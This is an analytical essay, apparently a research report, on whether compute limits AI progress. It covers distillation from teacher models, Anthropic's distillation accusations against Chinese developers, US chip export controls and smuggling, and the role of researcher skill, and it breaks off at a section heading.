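DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by trial and error. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long, and software checked the final answers. Training used about 5.3 million attempts in all. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries writes about a hundred attempts for each success, and it learns from each attempt only whether the answer was right.

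A student model can skip this search because it learns from solutions that have already passed a check. It also gets a target for every token instead of a single score at the end. DeepSeek trained several smaller models this way on 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning models. Ho estimates that the examples contain about 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them for two or three passes takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or very roughly 1,300 hours on a single H100. At $2 an hour, that costs less than $3,000.

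For comparison, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, with no teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this version scored 47.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, while the distilled version scored 72.6%. The distilled version also scored higher on PhD-level science questions (62.1% against 55.0%) and on a coding test (57.2% against 40.2%).

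The student may also learn things it wouldn't have found by itself. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning made the model better at problems it could already solve given enough tries, whereas distillation from R1 let it solve problems it couldn't solve before. The comparison covers only one small model, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning always has this limit.

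The $3,000, however, excludes what Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the Qwen models and what DeepSeek had paid to build the teacher. Running a teacher can also take a lot of electricity. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) measured how much distillation uses when one developer does all the work. Training a 1-billion-parameter student on a larger model's answers took 16.65 kilowatt-hours, including 10.6 to generate the answers, compared with 7.0 for training it on an existing dataset. The student's own training took 15% less energy than it did with the existing dataset, so a developer would have to reuse the answers many times to save energy overall.

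Quality barely improved for that student and fell for students with 7 and 13 billion parameters, probably because the teacher's answers were no better than the ones they replaced. Distillation doesn't reduce the total compute behind a model by much, if at all, unless people reuse the teacher's work. It mainly lets a follower benefit from compute that someone else has already used.

### The measured savings

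In an early result, *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) described a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT had 40% fewer parameters and scored 77.0 on a set of language tests, or 97% of BERT's 79.5. Training it took eight chips about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours, which is 3% of the 24,576 chip-hours used to train a different model, RoBERTa. The result is often summarized as 97% of the capability for 3% of the compute, which wrongly combines a comparison with BERT and a comparison with RoBERTa.

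DistilBERT also started with copies of half of BERT's layers. Its score fell by 3.7 points without them, compared with 3.0 points when Sanh and colleagues didn't train it to match BERT's probabilities. A developer that can only buy a rival's answers can't copy the rival's layers.

The R1 students are closer to what followers do today. The table compares them with R1 itself and with GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains PhD-level science questions, each with four answer choices.

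| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

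Training on a rival's outputs can save far more compute for someone who needs only one narrow skill than for someone who wants a generally capable model. The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH with a twenty-fifth of the parameters per token, but on GPQA it scores less than nine points above chance. The 7-billion-parameter student scores six times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but slightly lower on GPQA. Ho estimates that distillation saved several-fold in pretraining compute on GPQA and a factor of hundreds or more on MATH.

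These tests also all measure reasoning, so they can't show how much general knowledge the students lack. They may lack a lot, judging by OpenAI's "mini" models, which Ho treats as distilled versions of larger ones. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do much worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

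Olmo 3 is better evidence about broad ability. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its reasoning model comes close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on roughly a sixth as many tokens. The two models are about the same size, so Olmo 3 used roughly a sixth of the training compute, not counting the compute used by the teacher models. But its developers also used other techniques, including reinforcement learning, so distillation doesn't account for the whole saving. Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation.

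A saving much smaller than sixfold could explain why followers are so close. The 4.4-fold gap in training compute between GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max implied a lag of six to ten months for a follower whose compute doubles each year. If distillation halves the compute the follower needs, the gap shrinks to 2.2-fold and the expected lag to three to five months, close to recent figures for the best open-weight models. If distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, the expected lag falls to about two months, which is shorter than the lag we observe. This is only a rough check, because the compute figures are speculative and the efficiency estimates may already include some of the gains from distillation.

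### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs in violation of its terms of service. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic believes they mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. It also reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, which can supply feedback for a developer's own reinforcement learning. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

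If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, as Ho assumes, MiniMax collected around 130 billion tokens, about thirty times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion, a tiny amount next to the 33 trillion tokens on which it pretrained V4-Pro, although a token of carefully chosen reasoning is much more useful for training than a token of ordinary web text. We can't tell from the number of exchanges how much the models trained on them improved. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers.

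Lv and Zhang covered the story the next day for the Chinese business news service Yicai in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*, which includes no reply from any of the three companies. The Chinese government answered a later accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the commerce ministry says that there is no evidence for the charge and that many American companies distill Chinese models. It adds that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. But Anthropic says MiniMax needed only a day to start distilling a new model, which weakens the ministry's argument about timing.

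Whether or not these particular companies did so, there is plenty of evidence that Chinese developers use American models in this way. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Its report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), gives several examples. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers short of compute because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it repeatedly.

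An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two other people Reuters interviewed, who know how Chinese developers work, called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The second view fits the numbers better. Distillation might explain a few months of the lag, but it also requires a good base model, and DeepSeek's efficiency gains came partly from new model designs that no one could copy from Claude's answers.

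Anthropic argues that distillation is a reason to keep restricting chips, because distilling on a large scale also takes advanced chips. This is only partly convincing. A developer needs many chips to pretrain a strong base model and to do reinforcement learning, but the distillation step can take very little compute, as it did for the models trained on R1's outputs.

### When the teacher's owner says no

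Distillation clearly makes compute less of a barrier to matching abilities that existing models already have. It can't do this for abilities that no available model has, and the owner of a frontier model decides who may use it. For instance, outsiders couldn't have trained on Mythos Preview's answers in the six weeks before Anthropic announced it. An owner can also sell a model's conclusions while hiding the reasoning behind them. That would make the outputs less useful for distillation, since the models distilled from R1 were trained on its full written reasoning. Anthropic is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers.

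But refusing access is expensive, because a company earns money from a model by selling its answers, and the answers customers value most are usually good training data as well. Withholding a model also stops working once someone releases the weights of another that is nearly as good. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can use it as a teacher for as long as they like, and can see its output probabilities too. If every American company cut off its Chinese rivals tomorrow, those rivals would lose access to only about the last three months of progress. The loss would grow over time, because they would have to make the next advances themselves.

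How much that hurts a follower depends partly on whether a student can surpass its teacher, which it can on particular tasks. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that a student as large as its teacher sometimes does better. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) finds that even a weaker teacher can improve a stronger student during pretraining. A student can also learn from several teachers at once. In a speech recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a single model classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, ten models averaged together got 61.1%, and one student trained on that average got 60.8%.

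Choosing among a teacher's answers also helps. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems on a typical try, but 90.0% at least once in 64 tries. A developer that can check the answers can keep only the correct ones, so the student trains on better work than the teacher usually produces. This could help the student do better on new problems, but doesn't guarantee it.

Becoming the best model overall is much harder, because the follower then has to find solutions that no teacher model can write. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which take a lot of compute. The Shanghai researchers who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers also warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could stop innovating and end up waiting for someone else's breakthrough.

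## What have limits on China's access to chips shown?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This is the nearest thing we have to an experiment on whether compute is the binding constraint, because China has skilled researchers, large technology companies and, through distillation, some of what American developers have learned. If Chinese developers can match the leading models with far fewer chips, controlling compute gives less control over AI than many people assume. The experiment is messy, though, because the American government kept changing the rules and Chinese companies kept finding ways around them.

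### Four years of controls

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, barred sales to China of Nvidia's best chips and of the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia then made slower chips that met the limits, including the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. BIS barred the H800 in 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 but lifted the block within months. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, a think-tank commentary on the H20 decision, argues that such restrictions might gain time but are not a strategy.

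Policy on the rest of the world changed just as often. Morrison Foerster's law firm summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), recounts that BIS issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and announced in May that it would not enforce the system. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the rules for China. From January 2026, officials judged applications to sell certain chips there case by case instead of refusing them by default. One condition caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive.

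The restrictions applied to chips that cross a border, so a Chinese company could still legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, and train a model on them over the internet. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that American officials were mapping this trade by August, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to it. According to BIS (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

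Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a license.

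A few days later the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Singapore-based Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

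### The size of the gap

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in December 2026 that the top five American developers have about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones. Estimates for the two countries as a whole are lower. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. Rhodium Group starts from a gap of about six to one between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms.

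The gap would be much wider if Chinese developers had only Chinese chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia started shipping in 2022. Huawei's total output of compute is therefore roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

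American controls limit both numbers. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the lithography machines that make the densest chips, and Chinese replacements probably won't be ready until after 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate with bigger chips, less precise arithmetic, and systems that link 8,192 chips. It also plans to stack layers of circuits from 2030. But Nvidia is improving too, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

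China's shortage of data centers is much smaller than its shortage of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a little over twice as much. *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts, where the builders delivered the first 120 within a year at a fifth of American costs. So construction and electricity probably don't explain why China has so much less AI compute.

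### How Epoch AI estimated Huawei's compute at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, uses satellite images to estimate the campus's compute. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the computers inside can draw.

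Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could get rid of. Four buildings had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing. They left out one zone of the campus because its buildings, though nearly identical in appearance, have far fewer cooling towers, and AI servers need much more cooling than ordinary ones.

They also looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower, and in another, colored "ghosts" on the fans indicated that they were moving. They thought three of the four buildings were running and expected the fourth to start by December.

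The chips at a site can't be identified from its power, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales over time and assumed that chips go into service four months after they are sold. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Each 910C is equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, and the 910Bs bring the total to 81,000.

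Horinger has about 7% as much compute as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The 90% interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, which is between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is right.

Converting chips into H100 equivalents also adds some uncertainty. Cottier and Bye rate a B300 at 2.5 H100s, while the comparison between Huawei and Nvidia implies about 3.5. With the lower rating, Huawei would produce about a twentieth as much compute as Nvidia, instead of a twenty-fifth.

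Bigger Chinese sites may be on the way. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) cites a report that the developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has finished a site that uses only Chinese chips and has more than three times Horinger's power capacity. But Z.ai had switched on only part of it by July, and the report describes clusters of 10,000 chips, less than a tenth as many as at Horinger.

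### The case that the controls failed

Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier despite the export controls. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a Stanford study that found China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead." If the controls were meant to keep China years behind, they have failed so far.

The limits may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) argues that compute constraints drove Chinese labs to experiment with alternatives to scaling. Luong compares the largest training runs of 2025, in which xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, 33 times the 1.5 × 10^25 that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. That gap overstates Alibaba's efficiency advantage, because OpenAI matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of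 the compute xAI used.

Kyle Chan gave more specific examples in testimony to a House committee in April 2026. DeepSeek developed a more efficient form of attention, the step in which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot developed another form that can handle up to a million tokens while using much less compute and memory.

These are real advances, but it is hard to show that scarcity caused them. A company with plenty of chips also wants attention mechanisms that use less compute, because it can then serve more customers with the same machines. Chinese developers publish many of their methods and American ones mostly don't, so outsiders see far more of the Chinese inventions. Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that developers with many more chips also work hard to save compute.

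IAPS quotes John Villasenor, who argued at the Brookings Institution in 2025 that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that China will eventually have both efficient methods and its own leading chips. IAPS replies that companies aren't selling off their chips, and that universities, which have few, aren't producing a growing share of new algorithms. This is a good answer to the claim that a shortage makes a developer better off now, but Villasenor expects the main benefit to come later, once Chinese factories catch up.

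The Chinese government is a partial exception to the rule that nobody gives up chips. Rhodium Group describes it as trying to forgo American chips to make the country self-reliant, which supports Villasenor's view that a shortage can help a domestic chip industry. Beijing is accepting fewer chips now to have a secure supply later, so its choice doesn't suggest that compute is unimportant.

### The case that compute binds

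Some leaders of Chinese AI companies think the chip shortage is hurting them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, warned in January 2026 that the gap with American models might be widening.

Executives whose companies are behind have a reason to blame the chips, so what the companies do is better evidence than what the executives say. Chinese companies rent a large amount of compute abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article that relays a *South China Morning Post* report, puts it at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's 1.5 million chips, at half an H100 each, are equivalent to only 750,000, so Chinese companies were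 renting more compute overseas than Huawei would add that year. They would be unlikely to pay for so much if better methods could easily replace it.

The most direct evidence of how losing overseas computing would affect Chinese AI companies comes from a Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). People familiar with Moonshot's plans said the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing.

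We can roughly estimate how that would affect Moonshot's position. Suppose each new model comes out three months behind the frontier, and the company falls another month behind every month until its next release. With a release every six months, its lag ranges from three to nine months and averages six. With a release every year, it ranges from three to fifteen months and averages nine. The lag would be longer if new models also started further behind, which seems likely for a company that has lost much of its compute. But this estimate relies on a forecast from anonymous sources about a complete cutoff, which hasn't happened.

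Rhodium Group has estimated how much American policy could change the compute gap under two scenarios. In one, the government lets Chinese firms rent chips through the big American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 to China.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
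|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

Strict enforcement would double American firms' compute advantage over Chinese firms, from about six to one to about twelve to one. By 2030, though, the gap depends at least as much on how many chips China can make as on American policy.

### What blurs the result

The controls never cut Chinese developers off from American chips, partly because of smuggling, so the past four years can't show how they would do without those chips. In *No Red Flags*, written for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Based on the power H100 clusters draw, that would equal around 1.2 million H100s, or about fifteen Horingers.

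Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Mismatches like this are common, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But they calculate that the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is the price of an AI server. They estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

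The trade data is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, though the 1.5 gigawatt figure also relies on private sources that outsiders can't check. Direct sightings involve far fewer chips. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that an Israeli security firm found 32 banned B300s on China Telecom's network. This proves that some chips got past the controls but doesn't show how many.

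Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all make the controls look less effective than a complete cutoff would be. Lack of money makes them look more effective, because Chinese developers would have less compute than American ones even if they could buy any chip. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in one year. Luong cites estimates for 2025 of at least $350 billion for the four American companies and less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, though another estimate puts Chinese spending at $98 billion. Lack of money doesn't explain the whole gap, because companies also spend less on chips when export controls stop them from buying the ones they want.

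Chinese developers also don't need to own all the chips that run their models. They release the weights of many models, and Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that data centers built with American chips help those models spread. A Chinese company can therefore reach foreign users on someone else's machines and keep more of its own chips for research.

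### After November 2026

The new restrictions test the premise more harshly, but if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which restriction mattered most. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, notes that smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models all came under pressure in the same month.

Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.5 is, so far, better evidence that the company depended on American models than that it lacked chips. Z.ai had planned to release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but missed the date. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The chip rule took effect only on November 19, so it can't explain much of a delay to a model due that month.

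The same person said the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If so, Z.ai still needs foreign compute even though it has a data center full of Chinese chips. In the meantime, it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, which would be another case of a developer getting the same performance from a smaller model.

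Comparing Chinese developers might help to separate the causes. If chips are the main constraint, companies that relied on renting them abroad should slow down more than those with large clusters at home. If access to American models matters more, those that distilled these models most should slow down most, wherever their chips are. Neither comparison will be possible for some months, because overseas data centers have until mid-February to get their licenses, and Chinese developers will keep releasing models they trained before the rule.

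## Can skilled researchers make up for a lack of compute?

Chinese developers that lose their foreign chips will still have their researchers, and in principle a developer could make up for a shortage of compute by hiring skilled researchers. Skill might even be scarcer than compute, because some of it spreads only from person to person.

### Skill that nobody can write down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on by working together and can't fully put into words. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compare it to riding a bicycle, which most people can't explain how they do.

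In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how this kind of skill spreads among scientists. A Canadian defense laboratory had invented a new gas laser, the TEA laser, and seven British laboratories had built or were building their own. The parts were cheap, and anyone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. But nobody Collins interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, by visiting it, telephoning it or sending someone to work there. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed.

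In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later gave an example of what the articles left out. People who had seen a working laser knew to mount a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode, but people who had only a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the connecting wire too long for the laser to work. Experience also teaches people what they can ignore. One laboratory couldn't machine its electrodes as precisely as it thought necessary, while an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail with complete success.

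The atomic bomb is a closer comparison to AI, because it also requires a scarce physical input. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought designing a bomb would be easy once somebody had made the plutonium, so he advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory. According to a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* based on work with Spinardi, the first plans for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

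In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Copying it took the Soviets four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Decades later, American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed five years to become useful. One of them had tried and failed to put the necessary knowledge into a classified textbook.

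The bomb is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than the laser. As MacKenzie acknowledges, some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, so they had a reason to stress judgment that only tests could build. The Soviets also had to create an industry to make plutonium. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but it still took five years, from 1947 to 1952, to build its own. That suggests first-hand experience was a poor substitute for an existing nuclear industry.

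### What is hard to write down about training a model

AI developers can write down much more of their method than the laser builders could. Code does the same thing on any suitable machine, and DeepSeek publishes detailed descriptions of its designs. But published descriptions rarely include the ideas the developer tried and dropped, or how its engineers noticed that something was going wrong.

Researchers have to guess which improvements in small models will also work in large ones, since many don't. Suppose a lab has ten ideas, of which only two would work at full scale, and enough compute to test three. If it picks at random, it will find 0.6 good ideas on average. If its researchers can tell in advance that four of the ten won't work, three tests among the remaining six will find one good idea on average. A lab without that judgment would need five tests to do as well, so good judgment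 saves two large experiments out of five.

People in the field call this judgment research taste. Researchers probably acquire it by seeing how ideas turn out in large experiments, and they see more of those at a company with a lot of compute. If so, the leading labs have some of their talent because they already had the chips to run those experiments.

Rescuing a failing run also takes experience. A large run can last for months, and sometimes the loss suddenly jumps. The cause may be bad data, a faulty chip, a bug, or settings that change the model's parameters too quickly. The engineers can wait for the loss to recover, or go back to a saved copy of the model and discard the work done since. At $2 an hour per chip, each discarded day costs about $98,000 with the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3, and $4.8 million with 100,000 chips. An engineer who has seen the problem before is therefore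 worth much more to a bigger company.

### Companies with plenty of chips and weaker models

Meta and xAI fell behind despite having enormous data centers, so compute is not all that matters. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) describes both companies as "long stuck in AI's second tier."

In August 2025 Meta began completely overhauling its AI work. It went on a hiring spree, reportedly offering a few researchers more than $100 million each. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the new group's first model in April 2026. By July an updated version scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to the firm's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57. Moonshot had only about 300 employees that spring, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI hiring boom belies a struggling job market* (2026), so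 Meta was trailing a company with far fewer people and chips.

Meta seems to have caught up since then. Its *Muse Wonder* (October 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on several tests of coding, memory and work as an agent. These are Meta's own claims, but if they are right, it went from rebuilding its software to reaching the frontier in fourteen months.

Meta's earlier trouble is good evidence that chips weren't enough. Its recovery doesn't show that the new researchers could have done the same without so many chips, because Meta added researchers and chips at the same time. It trained the new models at Prometheus, a data center that draws about a gigawatt, and it credits their better performance on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models.

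xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, is a similar case. OpenAI had matched its Grok 4 with far less compute, and the later Grok 4.3 scored just 38 on Artificial Analysis's index. Then in July 2026 the company released Grok 4.5, which scored 54. It was the first Grok trained with help from Cursor, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, as Moon reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed in August with 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's two best models, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

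A few days later SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. In *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, Pearl (2026) relays an account from anonymous insiders of Elon Musk's first meeting with Cursor's staff. Musk reportedly told them that xAI had fallen behind and that they were there to help it catch up.

Since then xAI has fallen behind again. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Musk admitted in November that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 5, which Musk had planned for the first quarter of 2026, still hadn't appeared in early December. xAI's engineers had also spent six to eight months rewriting the software that trains and runs its models.

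The 23-point gain from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.6 suggests that xAI had been short of something other than chips. It may have lacked data as well as skill. Cursor's customers are programmers, and a record of how they work could be very useful for training a model to write code.

### Skilled teams with fewer chips

DeepSeek's researchers are mostly young and trained in China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company "hires on ability, not experience." Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found that other Chinese developers hire in much the same way. In June 2026 they compared job advertisements from six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, with those from American labs. The American labs asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience and the Chinese companies for 1.6. Counting only the advertisements that gave a number raised the Chinese average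 to 3.4 years, which is still a large difference.

Chinese companies may have reasons to hire this way besides thinking experience is overrated. The government pushes universities to find jobs for their graduates through campus recruitment, which accounts for nearly a fifth of the engineering openings in the Chinese data. Experienced people may also be hard to hire, if those who trained at American labs don't want to leave.

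DeepSeek's success is good evidence that a developer can build excellent models without many veterans of OpenAI or Google. It is weaker evidence that skill can replace compute, because DeepSeek may have shared about 50,000 chips with its parent hedge fund. That is far fewer than Meta has, but far more than a university would have. DeepSeek also seems to want more compute, since it has advertised a job at a data center in Inner Mongolia.

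Start-ups founded by famous researchers have also sought compute. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In September 2024, when it had about ten employees, the company raised $1 billion to spend on computing power and hiring. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product.

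These are large sums for companies with little besides their staff, so investors must have thought the staff were valuable. But $1 billion covers only about nine days of Anthropic's current spending on compute and infrastructure. If the founders had believed that skill could largely replace chips, they would have needed much less money.

### What researchers' pay shows

High pay suggests that skill is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power.

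DeepSeek pays well by Chinese standards. Its junior researchers get 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, compared with an average of 47,000 to 78,000 for all AI jobs, according to TechNode's *Data showed AI job postings surge 29-fold* (2025). The title refers to the networking site Maimai, where new AI jobs grew 29-fold between January 2024 and July 2025. The recruitment site Boss Zhipin recorded growth of only 74% in 2025, according to Caixin Global. Demand for AI staff in China has clearly risen, but Maimai's figure probably exaggerates how much.

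Even the American salaries are small next to the cost of compute, since $350,000 would rent only 20 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. A company that thought one more researcher would help much more than another 20 chips would shift its budget towards hiring. But it might not be able to replace large amounts of compute this way, since there may be only a few hundred people in the world it really wants to hire.

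The amount of compute their ideas affect helps explain why these few people are paid so much. A researcher who made Anthropic's nearly $40 billion a year of compute 1% more productive would be worth around $400 million a year. The same improvement would be worth $400,000 to a company that spends $40 million. The companies with the most compute can therefore afford to outbid any developer that tries to make up for a lack of chips by hiring the best people. Such a developer might do better to look for talented people whom nobody has noticed yet, which is roughly what DeepSeek did.

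AI systems could ease the talent shortage if they take over more of the research, but a lab also needs chips to run those systems.

### Whether researchers follow chips

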